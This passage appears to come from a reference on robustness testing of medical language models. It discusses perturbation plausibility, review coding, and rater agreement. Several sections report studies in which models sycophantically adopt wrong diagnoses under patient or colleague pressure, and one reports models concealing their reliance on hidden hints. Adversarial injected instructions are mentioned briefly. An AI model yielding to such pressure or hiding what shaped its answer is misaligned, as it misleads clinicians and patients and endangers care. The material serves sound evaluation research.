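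The tester's purpose affects what the results mean. A tester who tries 50 false values and keeps the most damaging one has a plausible prompt, but the failure rate on such prompts is a poor guide to how often ordinary typing errors cause failures. Reporting how the tester chose the value is therefore more useful than arguing about motives.

The false value also needs a validity check. If 7.1 is the only result the model can see, treating it as an emergency is correct, and the tester would be marking down a good answer. To make the test fair, the tester could leave in a result of 4.1 from an hour earlier and a normal heart tracing. The right answer would then be to repeat the measurement at once, before starting treatment.

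Real patients sometimes deceive their clinicians too. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed two online samples of US adults, the second limited to people aged 50 or over. In the first sample, 81.1% had at some time withheld information relevant to their care from a clinician, compared with 61.4% in the second. Some had deliberately left out a medicine they were taking (15.5% and 10.4%). The most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured.

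These figures count people who had ever held something back, so they don't measure how many visits or messages involve withholding. People may also be more or less open with a chatbot. But the survey is good evidence that a prompt in which a patient deliberately conceals a medicine is plausible.

Invented symptoms are harder to classify. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) had a language model play difficult patients in conversations with five other models playing the doctor. They call the patients' behaviours adversarial but base each one on clinical literature, including research that found exaggerated or fabricated symptoms in 15% to 50% of assessments, depending on the setting. The doctor models' diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 22.4 percentage points when patients made up symptoms and by 9.9 when they withheld facts.

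Chang and colleagues' rules could be read as classing patients who lie as either realistic or adversarial. Their definition of adversarial covers only deceptive intent that wouldn't arise in real clinical interactions, and some patients do lie to clinicians. But their list of innocent explanations for false information includes only faulty memory, handover mistakes and incomplete notes. It seems better to count patients who lie as plausible, since some people will lie to a model that is open to the public.

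A plausible perturbation can still be scored wrongly. In one of Luo and colleagues' example scripts, a patient with a harmless inner-ear cause of dizziness also reports slurred speech and blurred vision. A doctor who heard this ought to worry about a stroke. Luo and colleagues scored the models against the original diagnosis, so part of the 22.4-point drop may come from reasonable answers to false information.

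### The prompt, the change and the conversation

When a test swaps the patient's sex in a message about chest pressure, both versions are realistic, even though the swap itself doesn't correspond to any clinical event. Men and women both get chest pressure, and a doctor might send either message on an ordinary day. If the model calls an ambulance for the man but offers the woman an appointment, the hospital needs to know about this bias, and finding it requires comparing the responses to both messages.

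The swap instruction that Chang and colleagues quote comes from *The MedPerturb Dataset* by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), who gave it to a language model that rewrote their cases. The models under test received a finished case, without the instruction, and questions such as whether the patient should come into a clinic.

Many perturbations begin with an instruction to a rewriting model, so the presence of one is a poor guide to whether the perturbation is plausible. Gourabathina and colleagues also told their rewriting model to "add uncertain language to this patient message". No clinician would send that instruction, but patients often send clinics messages that express uncertainty.

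Other researchers treat demographic swaps as a standard check. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) includes them among six perturbations of 240 cases, along with noise, colloquial wording and emotional language. The swaps test whether a model's assessment stays the same when the patient's demographics change.

The rule does guard against a real problem, because swaps easily go wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a fixed opening to exam questions to see whether race and sex changed the answers. One altered question began with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman". When the answer changed, the model might have been responding to race, sex, age or the contradictory description. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that the openings can conflict with the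 cases, and describe their results as stress-test sensitivities, not as estimates of how often such changes happen in real use.

Swapping a patient's sex can change the right answer even when the case stays coherent. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain usually needs a pregnancy test, but a man with the same pain doesn't. Gourabathina and colleagues reduced this risk by first removing cases that involved conditions such as ovarian cancer, prostate cancer or pregnancy. With this precaution, a sex swap seems a reasonable test of bias, as long as the tester judges each prompt separately and doesn't present the swap as something that happens in clinics.

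A reviewer who looks only at the change can therefore reach a different verdict from one who looks at the finished prompt. Purkayastha and colleagues also had a language model rate small changes to cases for plausibility. It gave 5 out of 5 to changing a 24-year-old man with an inflamed bowel to a woman, which Chang and colleagues' rule would reject. The rating makes sense if it describes the new patient, since many young women have this illness. But the ratings are weak evidence in general and can't help a tester filter prompts, because none of the 900 attempted changes failed for being implausible.

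For a chatbot, the realism of the whole conversation matters too. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts of a case, then had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. They based four kinds of patient on documented behaviour, such as bringing online research to an appointment or avoiding doctors for fear of a serious diagnosis. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.

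Each of the patient's protests is believable, and so is their order. The first message is less believable because it gives all the facts of an exam question or published case report in the first person. The usage logs showed that patients write much less. Whether someone calls this test realistic may therefore depend on whether they judge the protests or the first message.

Most changes in diagnosis came after the first protest, so a tester who doubts that many patients would insist three times could stop after one and still find most of the effect. Manoranjan and colleagues also included a patient who expressed mild doubt without naming any diagnosis. That patient changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients with a specific wrong belief. If the test had used only wrong beliefs, a tester could easily have blamed the false information for what was largely a reaction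 to disagreement.

The patients in Luo and colleagues' study raise a different problem because their behaviour never changes during the conversation. A real patient might invent a symptom to get attention, then admit the truth when a doctor asks about it directly. Each lie may be plausible, but patients who never take one back may be rarer than patients who lie. Luo and colleagues say openly that they chose experimental control over realism here.

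It helps to record separately whether the prompt, the pair of prompts and the conversation are plausible, because different claims depend on each. A claim about whether a model can handle a kind of message requires a plausible prompt. A claim about sex bias requires two plausible prompts, which should differ only in the patient's sex. A claim about whether a model gives in to pressure requires a plausible conversation.

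### Plausible, frequent and harmful

Testers often conflate plausibility with frequency. For example, Purkayastha and colleagues gave their judge a scale on which 1 means impossible, 2 unlikely, 3 plausible, 4 realistic and 5 common. A rare but entirely believable message has no obvious place on this scale. A tester who keeps only prompts that score 4 or 5 may exclude unusual emergencies.

Suppose a patient with arthritis writes that she takes her methotrexate every day and asks what helps with mouth ulcers. Arthritis patients normally take this drug once a week. Daily use can be fatal, and mouth ulcers can be a sign of poisoning. The right answer tells her to stop the drug and get urgent medical help. This message is plausible even though few patients will send it.

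In a hypothetical example, a hospital's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month. If 20,000 contain typos that cause wrong advice 1% of the time, that makes 200 errors, most of them minor. If ten patients report taking methotrexate daily and the model misses the danger half the time, that makes five errors, any of which could kill someone. Typos cause 40 times as many errors, but the hospital should fix the methotrexate problem first.

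This reasoning fits the medical device standard ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (ISO, 2019). Risk is straightforward to assess when that probability is known, but for rare prompts it usually isn't known. A hospital would need a very large sample of messages to tell whether it receives five or fifty reports of daily methotrexate use in every 100,000.

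The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses that situation in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It notes that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many such errors cannot be anticipated until someone watches people use the device. The FDA therefore considers severity more meaningful than probability in deciding which errors a manufacturer needs to eliminate or make less harmful.

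This is a good argument for testing severe cases before anyone knows how common they are. But a tester can imagine a disaster for almost any drug, so the argument needs a limit. Plausibility can provide one by excluding prompts that no real user would send.

Some realistic perturbations have very little effect. In Luo and colleagues' conversations, vague or incoherent patients caused no significant drop in accuracy, probably because they still gave the models enough information. A tester who ranked perturbations by realism alone might spend a lot of time testing such behaviours.

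An implausible prompt can also be harmful, as the example of instructions in an uploaded document showed. Chang and colleagues recommend using adversarial stress tests and clinically plausible tests side by side, since they address different questions.

### When the user is a patient

Chang and colleagues define plausibility by what a practising clinician could ask. They don't seem to have applied this definition strictly, because they coded at least one test built from patients' questions as plausible. But someone who applies the rules literally to a patient-facing chatbot can misjudge whether a test is plausible.

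A man with chest pressure might write, "please just tell me its heartburn, i cant afford an ambulance". He is pressing the model to accept a false premise, which the rules treat as a sign of intentional misrepresentation. Yet he is frightened and short of money, and a health chatbot must handle messages like his well. One of Manoranjan and colleagues' simulated patients behaves similarly, pushing for a diagnosis that feels more acceptable than the model's.

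Patients also state mistakes as facts. A clinician who doubts a colleague's opinion may ask the model to check it, but a patient who is sure she has a pulled muscle will ask for stretches. Chang and colleagues excuse false information when the prompt presents it as something to clarify. Many false assumptions in health forum posts would not meet that condition, because the person doesn't know there is anything to clarify.

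The rule about form also needs adjusting, because the same words can be plausible from one user and implausible from another. A doctor is unlikely to send "chest hurts", "40 min now" and "sweating" as three separate messages, but people text like this every day. "Troponin not available" is normal in a doctor's note but would be strange from most patients at home.

Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote their cases in the first person, so they excluded patients who were under 12, unconscious, dead or otherwise unable to give their own history. This removed 16.2% of the cases from MedQA and 5.0% of those from DiagnosisArena, a set of harder cases based on published reports.

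This was right for messages in the first person, but people in the Copilot logs also asked on behalf of relatives. A parent can describe a newborn's fever but may leave out things that only a doctor would notice. A tester who drops these cases will miss some of the most urgent questions that a public chatbot receives. Rewriting the cases from the parent's point of view takes more work but keeps them in the test.

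### Questions to ask of any perturbation

These questions are this reference's own synthesis of the rules and the objections to them. Nobody has tested whether they help reviewers agree.

1. Who would send this prompt, and to which tool? The tester should be able to describe a person and a situation, such as a daughter typing on her phone while her father sweats on the sofa.
2. Would that person put it this way? If only the form is wrong, as with a bracketed placeholder, changing the wording may be enough.
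3. Does the prompt still make sense when someone reads it from start to finish, along with any earlier messages?
4. Is the answer key still right? A physician should check this using only what the model can see.
5. If the test compares two prompts, is each one ordinary by itself, and do they differ in anything besides the feature under test?
6. How did the tester choose this change? A typing error drawn at random from real notes and one selected for the damage it does may look identical, but their failure rates mean different things.
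7. How often do real users send something like this, and what is the evidence? "Unknown" is an acceptable answer, but it rules out any claim about the routine error rate.
8. What is the worst thing that could happen to a patient who followed a wrong answer? If it is death or lasting injury, a rare prompt may still belong in the test.

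## How reviewers have judged plausibility across studies

Chang and colleagues worked out their rules while sorting 33 published studies. They judged only a third of the studies clinically plausible, but some of those judgments were close, and other careful readers could have put the share anywhere from about 27% to 45%.

### The review and its results

Chang and colleagues registered their protocol in advance. On 23 September 2025, they searched five medical and technical databases and the preprint servers arXiv and medRxiv for work published since the start of 2023. The search returned 9,440 records, or 5,331 without duplicates. They read 75 papers in full and kept 33.

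The reviewers included only studies that reported results from a robustness test and compared them with a benchmark. They excluded tools that only summarise information, such as those that write discharge summaries. This leaves a gap, because summaries were the most common request in Duke's logs.

The literature was very new. Of the 33 studies, none dated from 2023, six from 2024, and 27 from 2025. Just over half were arXiv preprints.

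Two board-certified physicians extracted the data independently. They settled disagreements by discussion and could turn to a third reviewer if that failed. Each study got a single code for plausibility. Eleven were coded Yes, three Mixed and 19 No. The physicians attributed 15 of the No codes to intentional misrepresentation, three to workflow violations and one to attribute mutation.

Involving clinicians didn't guarantee a plausible test. Experts whose field matched the topic helped with 19 studies, and eight of these (42%) got a Yes, compared with three of the other 14 (21%). With so few studies, a gap of that size would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time. Five of the 14 also had help from a medical student or from experts in other fields, such as the obstetrician who graded the answers in the small-talk study by Safrai and colleagues, so the comparison isn't between having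 experts and having none.

The article doesn't report how often the two physicians agreed before they talked, so it's hard to know how many of the codes were close calls. Two people who assigned codes at random, in the review's final proportions, would agree on about 45% of the studies (0.33² + 0.09² + 0.58²). If the physicians had initially agreed on 27 of the 33 studies (82%), their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been only 0.67.

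The single code also gives every study the same weight. One study coded Yes asked models a single clinical question, while another used about 27,000 different prompts. The headline figure of a third is therefore a share of studies, not of test prompts.

### Definitions that settle some of the codes

The review also labels each study by method, and two of these labels overlap with the plausibility codes. It defines adversarial prompts as ones designed to exploit a model's weaknesses "rather than to simulate routine clinical uncertainty". A study gets a No for plausibility if it relies mainly on adversarial intent. So when the physicians labelled a study's prompts adversarial, they had more or less decided that the study was implausible.

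The physicians gave a No to all ten studies that used only adversarial prompts, which make up more than half of the 19. The finding that adversarial tests are implausible is thus largely true by definition, though the physicians gave a Yes to one red-teaming study that used both adversarial and misleading prompts.

The label for misleading prompts creates the opposite problem. The review defines these prompts as adding confusing, incomplete or contradictory information "within a clinically plausible scenario". Taken literally, this means every study that used only misleading prompts should have got a Yes, but only seven of the 13 did. One got Mixed and five got a No.

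Of the five studies, one added small talk, one added distracting remarks, and one added cues based on biases that mislead doctors. In the fourth, *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the facts. In the fifth, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), Pan and colleagues built an automated red-teaming system.

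On a charitable reading, the method label may describe only the patient's case, while the plausibility code describes the whole prompt, including whatever the tester added. A prompt that adds an unbelievable sentence to a believable case would then be labeled misleading and still get a No for plausibility. I think the physicians probably meant this, though the article doesn't say so.

The article also gives two different rules for rating a study No. In the methods section, a study gets a No when its main evaluation relies on implausible prompts. In a chart caption, it gets a No only if none of its tests are plausible, and Mixed if some are. A study with seven kinds of cue, three of them natural, could get a No under the first rule and Mixed under the second.

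### Small talk and stray remarks

Safrai and colleagues put a sentence of small talk after every sentence of 122 questions from the last part of the US medical licensing exam, and asked each question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The small talk lowered ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.8% to 56.6%, mostly because its accuracy on the open-ended questions fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. ChatGPT-4 did no worse with small talk than without it. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 to pick out the relevant information first didn't help.

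The main reason to answer No is the form of the added sentences. Besides the strict alternation, they all refer to "the person", as in "The person biked to the park", which is an odd way to refer to a patient in a note. The content is slightly off too. Safrai and colleagues asked ten more online workers for things they would say to a doctor, then used a language model to measure how close in meaning these and other sentences were to the exam questions. The small talk scored 0.601, about halfway between random sentences from ChatGPT-4 (0.562) and the sentences for doctors (0.645).

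Small talk is an ordinary part of medicine, which supports a Yes. *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (2025) notes that the Roter Interaction Analysis System, an established scheme for coding medical conversations, separates social and emotional talk from talk about the task. A No still seems right for this test, but the reason should be a workflow violation.

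In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to each MedQA question. They took a medical term from one of the wrong answers and had GPT-4o write an irrelevant sentence around it. In half of the test, the term has a non-medical meaning, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer." In the other half, the condition belongs to someone other than the patient, such as a relative, friend or pet.

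The best argument for answering No is that the testers chose each term because it pointed to a wrong answer, and real chatter isn't selected that way. Vishwanath and colleagues call the sentences "comically irrelevant" but say they designed them to mimic realistic distractions.

The exam format makes added distractions more effective. In one question about a boy with painful urination and red urine, the added sentence has him joking that a mystery novel's plot is "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o called this a "hint" and chose the virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that such a virus doesn't usually cause urinary infections. Relying on a detail like this would be bad medical practice, but it is fairly sensible in an exam because exam writers seldom include a detail for no reason. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the model treating the case as a puzzle.

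Many of the remarks about other people, however, are quite believable. In one question, a drowsy man's aunt mentions that her friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. Worried relatives say things like this, and dictation software would transcribe them. But the same half of the test can also produce a remark about an aunt's fish having a heart attack, so even this half is hard to give a single code.

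Removing the wordplay would hardly change the results. The wordplay lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points in proprietary models and 10.9 in general open-source ones, while the remarks about other people lowered it by 3.7 and 10.6. If a reviewer accepts those remarks as plausible, the study's main finding still holds.

Pan and colleagues gave their system some of the same example sentences, including the ones about the novel and the zodiac sign, so the two "No" codes are at least consistent with each other.

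Testers could take distractions from real records so that few reviewers would dispute them. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), which tested distractions on neurosurgery questions, points out that medical notes often contain redundant text, templates and passages copied from earlier notes. Clinicians learn to skip these, and a model has to do the same.

### Opinions, votes and hints

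In five of the studies, the model is told that someone favours a wrong answer or has rejected the right one. Reviewers judged this plausible in four of the studies but not in the fifth.

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was the study rated No for plausibility. The researchers added one of seven sentences, each based on a bias that affects doctors, to each of 1,273 MedQA questions. One sentence says that the patient is convinced of a wrong answer, another that doctors most often diagnose the case that way, and another that the model recently saw a similar patient with that diagnosis. The researchers tested six models, all now old.

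The sentence "You believe most of your colleagues think that [wrong answer] is the correct answer" lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 24.9%. The claim about what doctors most often diagnose came next, at 18.2%. Telling the model that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer lowered accuracy the least, by 8.1%.

The strongest reason to judge the prompts implausible is their wording, since users don't tell a chatbot what it believes about its colleagues. Schmidgall and colleagues also inserted answer options into fixed sentences, which sometimes produced nonsense. In one example, the hospital "has been using" the option "Maintain regular annual mammography appointment" for ten years. They describe their examples as "somewhat simplistic".

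But several of the situations are common. Patients arrive convinced of a diagnosis, and doctors say that a set of symptoms usually means a particular condition. These two cues would easily meet the review's rules if they were better worded.

In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested a cue very similar to the colleagues cue. They added a statement to MedQA questions falsely claiming that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. Reviewers gave this cue a Yes for plausibility. It is easier to imagine a user writing it because it attributes an opinion to other people instead of to the model.

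Chang and colleagues praise this study for its "inquisitive or testing tone". That description fits the milder version of the statement, in which the physicians thought a certain answer "might not be" right, but not the firm version, in which they ruled that answer out. The firm version caused more errors.

Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which tested whether people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. They asked GPT-4o to match circles, identify a brain tumour in a scan and assess a child's mental state from a drawing of a house. In the full-pressure version of the tumour task, the user claimed to be in a room with five other doctors and passed on their answers one at a time. The model had to confirm that it had recorded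 each one, then reply with a single letter.

Without pressure, GPT-4o was right in all ten runs of each task. When all five colleagues gave the wrong answer, it was right in five runs on the circles, four on the tumour and none on the drawing. When one of the five gave the right answer, it was right in eight runs on the circles, ten on the tumour and none on the drawing.

One argument for a Yes is that doctors do discuss scans in groups, and one of them might well tell a model what the others think. The circles aren't clinical, but the reviewers only extracted the parts of a study that bear on clinical decisions, so they may have ignored that task. The form of the exchange is much harder to defend, because it's difficult to picture a doctor who reads out five votes, waits for an acknowledgement after each and then forbids the model to explain itself. If small talk after every sentence is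 too regular to be realistic, this exchange is too regular as well.

The review's description of the study is also puzzling. It cites Shoval et al. as an example of research that makes plausible changes to details such as secondary symptoms or laboratory values, but the study varied only what the colleagues said.

Reviewers gave a plausibility rating of Yes to *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this kind. Ji, Guo and colleagues added seven types of hint to 1,804 multiple-choice questions, with each hint pointing to one of two answer options. Including the original question, that makes 15 versions of each item and about 27,000 prompts. They counted a failure when a model switched to the hinted option after choosing a different one without the hint. They also checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

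Some of the hints resemble things that clinicians write, such as a suggested answer or an appeal to a clinical guideline. Ji and colleagues reasonably argue that doctors' questions often contain the doctors' own biases. Other hints, such as highlighting an answer choice or building a preference for an option into the scoring instructions, belong to exams or computer code. A doctor's question about a patient doesn't come with answer choices or scoring instructions.

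The effects also varied by type of hint. The guideline hint had little effect on the models' answers or on how open their reasoning was. A hint hidden in structured metadata was among the worst for openness, and models admitted to it less than 10% of the time on average. The single Yes for the whole study's plausibility doesn't show that one of its most natural hints was among the least harmful.

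The table sets similar cues side by side.

| What the model is told | Study with a No | Study with a Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues hold a wrong view | Schmidgall and colleagues: most of your colleagues favour this answer | Lim and colleagues: other physicians ruled out the right answer. Shoval and colleagues: five doctors chose this answer |
| A patient or user favours a wrong answer | Schmidgall and colleagues: the patient is convinced of it | Ji and colleagues: the user suggests it |
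| The model has already given an answer | Schmidgall and colleagues: you were previously confident of it | Ji and colleagues: the prompt refers to the model's previous response |

The researchers' intent doesn't explain why the studies received different codes. Schmidgall and colleagues wanted to imitate biases that doctors really have, while Ji and colleagues call their own hints "manipulative". Wording explains the difference from Lim and colleagues fairly well, but not the difference from the other two. Under the chart's rule, the Schmidgall and Ji studies should probably both have been coded Mixed.

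The fifth study, *Evaluating the Impact of Authoritative and Subjective Cues on Large Language Model Reliability* (2025), asked five models one question about where a psychiatric drug belongs in a treatment guideline. All the models answered correctly when the question was neutral. Accuracy fell to 45% when the user misremembered the answer, and to 1% when the user attributed the wrong answer to an authority such as a teacher.

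Four of the review's five authors also wrote this study, including one of the two physicians who did the coding and the third reviewer assigned to break ties. The "Yes" rating looks correct, because students and doctors often misremember guidelines. But people tend to find their own test questions natural, so it would have been better for an outsider to code this study.

### How far the headline moves

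The effect of recoding the disputed studies is easy to calculate.

| Change to the published codes | Studies with a Yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 33 | 33% |
| Yes for Safrai and colleagues, Schmidgall and colleagues, Vishwanath and colleagues, and Gourabathina and colleagues | 15 of 33 | 45% |
| No for Shoval and colleagues and Ji and colleagues | 9 of 33 | 27% |
| Mixed for Schmidgall and colleagues and Ji and colleagues | 10 of 33 | 30% |
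| Leave out the ten studies with only adversarial prompts | 11 of 23 | 48% |

A generous reader, who accepts small talk, stray remarks and bias cues as things that happen in clinics, would arrive at the 45%. This reader also accepts Gourabathina and colleagues' rewritten patient messages, which were rated No because of the instruction to swap the patient's gender. A strict reader, who rejects the relayed votes and the exam-style hints, would arrive at the 27%. The 30% is easier to defend than either figure because it comes from applying the same rule to two similar studies.

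In each of these versions, fewer than half of the studies get a clear Yes. Readers can be reasonably confident in that conclusion, but not in the exact figure of a third.

Researchers who hide instructions in an image aren't trying to imitate a doctor, so it's a little unfair to count them as failing to do so. Leaving out purely adversarial studies like these changes the question, and about half of the rest were plausible.

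The reviewers' backgrounds may have influenced the codes. Several of them work in psychiatry departments, and all four studies that focus on mental health got a Yes, compared with seven of the other 29. This might reflect a real difference, since psychiatric assessment depends heavily on conversation and opinion. The reviewers might also find it easier to imagine a colleague asking a question from their own field. We can't tell from only four studies, one of which is the reviewers' own.

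The codes also go out of date quickly. The review lists no expert involvement for Pan and colleagues, but the journal version of their paper describes three licensed clinicians who wrote 111 scenarios intended to provoke bias "while preserving clinical realism". The search is now more than a year old, and 27 of the 33 studies had appeared in the nine months before it, so the mix of tests may be quite different today.

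### What a better rating would need

No other review seems to have rated robustness tests for plausibility in this way. Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people evaluate medical models' answers, which is a separate matter because a model can give an excellent answer to an implausible prompt.

Researchers are still running the kinds of test that the review coded inconsistently. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that five models' accuracy fell to 35.5% when the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on about ten million scenarios, using six kinds of social pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A single code for a study that large would give readers very little information about its prompts.

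Rating individual prompts would be better, and a random sample of 200 would make this manageable even for a set of ten million. If raters found 80% of the sample plausible, the true share would probably be between 74% and 86%. The sample should consist of finished prompts, not just templates, because the strange sentence about mammography appeared only after the researchers filled in the blank. A study with several kinds of cue needs a separate sample for each.

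The scales below are one way to rate several aspects of realism separately, as Chang and colleagues suggest. Nobody has tested them.

| Statement to rate from 1 to 5 | A prompt that would score low |
|---|---|
| A real user could know or believe this | The patient's aunt has a fish that had a heart attack |
| A real user could put it this way | "You believe most of your colleagues think" |
| A real user could want this done | Explain why a diagnosis known to be wrong is right |
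| A real conversation could go like this | Five doctors' votes, with the model confirming each one |

Separate scales would have made the disputes above easier to resolve. The small talk would score well on the first scale and badly on the fourth, so a tester could see that the sentences were usable but the arrangement wasn't. Frequency needs its own question, so that reviewers don't mark down emergencies for being rare.

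The raters should come from the group that will use the tool, such as nurses for a nursing tool or patients for a public chatbot. They shouldn't have written any of the prompts. They also shouldn't know what the researchers called the test or how many errors it caused, because labelling a prompt as an attack makes it look more like one.

Mixing in some real prompts from usage logs, without telling the raters which they are, would help show how often raters reject real messages, which can be very strange. If they call 15% of the real prompts and 20% of the test prompts implausible, the test set is only slightly less realistic than ordinary use, though the 20% alone might look like a serious flaw.

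Raters should finish scoring before they discuss their ratings, and researchers should publish the agreement for each scale. Raters may disagree even with training and a rubric. In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, trained raters agreed poorly about qualities that needed interpretation, such as how factual an answer seemed. The paper warns that scoring by consensus "does not remove the underlying measurement uncertainty". It also notes that nobody rated the same answers twice, so individual raters may have been inconsistent too. Having raters score 20 or 30 prompts again a few weeks later would check this with little extra work.

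Kappa can mislead when nearly all the prompts are plausible. Suppose two raters review 100 prompts and each accepts 90. They accept the same 82 and reject the same two, so they agree on 84. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. The raters agree on most prompts but have shown almost no ability to pick out the same implausible ones. Researchers should therefore report the raw counts alongside kappa.

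Researchers should also keep the individual ratings. A prompt that one nurse rates 5 and another rates 1 shouldn't go into the dataset as a 3, since the nurses may disagree only because staff on their wards write notes differently.

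## Building everyday variations of a prompt and checking them

Some of the oddest test prompts, such as the one about the man who "presents with" a young woman, were sensible ideas that were badly written. Reading each finished prompt would catch such errors. Building prompts in a fixed order also helps, because it gives whoever reads them something definite to check them against.

### From source case to finished prompt

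For the woman with chest pressure, the order could look like this.

1. Take a source case whose answer clinicians have already agreed on. She needs an ambulance. The best sources are messages that people really sent, because a tester who starts from an exam question also has to undo its completeness.
2. List the facts that must stay fixed before writing anything. Hers are her age and sex, pressure in the chest, 40 minutes, onset at rest, sweating, and 50 mg of metoprolol twice a day. The list also covers silences. If the source doesn't mention a heart tracing, the new version shouldn't supply one or say that she hasn't had one.
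3. Change one thing, such as the spelling of "metoprolol" or the place where she mentions the sweating. A version that combines several changes is worth adding, but next to the single ones and not in place of them.
4. Check that the answer key and the urgency still hold. A physician who hasn't seen the key reads only the new message and writes down how soon she needs care. The physician then compares it with the source and says whether it sounds equally urgent. "A bit of pressure" may still earn an ambulance, but it's a milder message.
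5. Have clinicians rate plausibility separately, since a message can keep every fact and still sound like no patient who ever lived.

All of this should happen before anyone sees a model's answers.

### Sixty triage messages and one physician

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, followed most of these steps and published the results of their check. They took 60 vignettes from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Half included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the rest gave only symptoms and history. All were in the first person but laid out like a form, with headings such as "About me" and "My situation".

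A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient's message. The written protocol allowed it to change the form but not to add or remove facts. Each message kept any measurements from its vignette and added no new ones. Every message ended by asking whether the patient needed to be seen and how soon.

A physician with experience in emergency departments and telehealth then compared all 60 rewrites with their sources. The physician was one of the paper's authors but had not seen any model's answers.

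| Question about each rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| Are the facts the same? | 54 yes, 5 with a minor issue, 1 with a major issue |
| Is it clinically sound? | 50 yes, 6 with a minor issue, 4 with a major issue |
| Does it signal the same urgency? | 52 yes, 8 no |
| Does it sound like a patient, from 1 to 5? | 35 scored 5, 18 scored 4, 5 scored 3 and 2 scored 2 |

The researchers replaced eight rewrites that had changed the urgency or the content. Four softened the cues that made the case urgent. Two weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results. One made the narrator a relative of the patient, and one added "I don't have labs" when the source didn't mention labs.

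Softened urgency is probably the most dangerous of these faults, because a checklist of facts can miss it. Only six rewrites had any factual problem, so at least two of the eight that changed the urgency had every fact right. "I can't catch my breath" and "I'm a little breathless" would both pass a check for breathlessness. The error also biases the results against the models. A milder message gets milder advice, which is then scored against an answer key that still lists an ambulance. The tester concludes that models are unsafe when patients use their own words.

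One of the replaced messages came from a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes, whose results pointed to a dangerous build-up of acid in his blood. The form listed each result with its normal range and marked it as high or low. In the approved replacement, he mentions "something called the anion gap" and says that several results "are flagged", much as a patient might. But the replacement also changes "very thirsty" to "extremely thirsty", leaves out the normal ranges, and adds his worry that the results mean something serious about his diabetes. A strict reader could object to all three changes, and the added worry gives the model a hint.

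The replacement is also about 160 words long, far more than most people write to a chatbot, partly because it keeps content from the source case. The physician pointed out that some rewrites had kept units and normal ranges that patients don't usually type. The researchers left them in because their design required each rewrite to have the same content as its source, which limits how realistic a rewrite can be.

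### Cohen's kappa with two raters

One physician did the whole check, so nobody knows whether a second would have picked the same eight. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two raters. Suppose two physicians each judge whether 60 rewrites keep the urgency of their sources, with these invented results.

| | Second physician: same | Second physician: changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
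| First physician: same | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| First physician: changed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 52 | 8 | 60 |

They agree on 54 of the 60, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. Some of that would happen by luck, since both say "same" most of the time. If they had answered at random in these proportions, both would have said "same" in 50/60 × 52/60 of cases and both "changed" in 10/60 × 8/60. That makes the chance agreement, pₑ, 0.722 + 0.022, or about 0.744. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the physicians actually filled:

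κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.900 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744) = 0.61

The table is more useful than the kappa for someone who has to fix the prompts. The physicians flagged 12 rewrites between them but agreed on only six, and all 12 deserve another look. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty rewrites both missed. The second physician caught six of the first one's ten, or 60%. If the second physician's eight are also 60% of all the faulty rewrites, there are about 13 in total, and both physicians missed about one. This assumes that they work independently and flag only rewrites that are faulty. In practice they'll tend to miss the same subtle cases, so the true number could well be higher.

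Plain kappa doesn't suit a scale from 1 to 5, because it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With three or more raters, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which, like plain kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

### How much a model varies by itself

Even a carefully checked variation of a prompt can give a misleading result if the tester runs the original only once. Suppose a model gets each case right in 90% of runs. A tester runs each case once, keeps the ones the model got right and sends the same prompts again. About 10% of the answers will now be wrong, a flip rate of 10% with no change to the prompts. If misspelling a drug then gives a flip rate of 14%, the misspelling accounts for only about 4 percentage points. Testers can correct for this by running the original as often as the altered version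 and reporting both rates.

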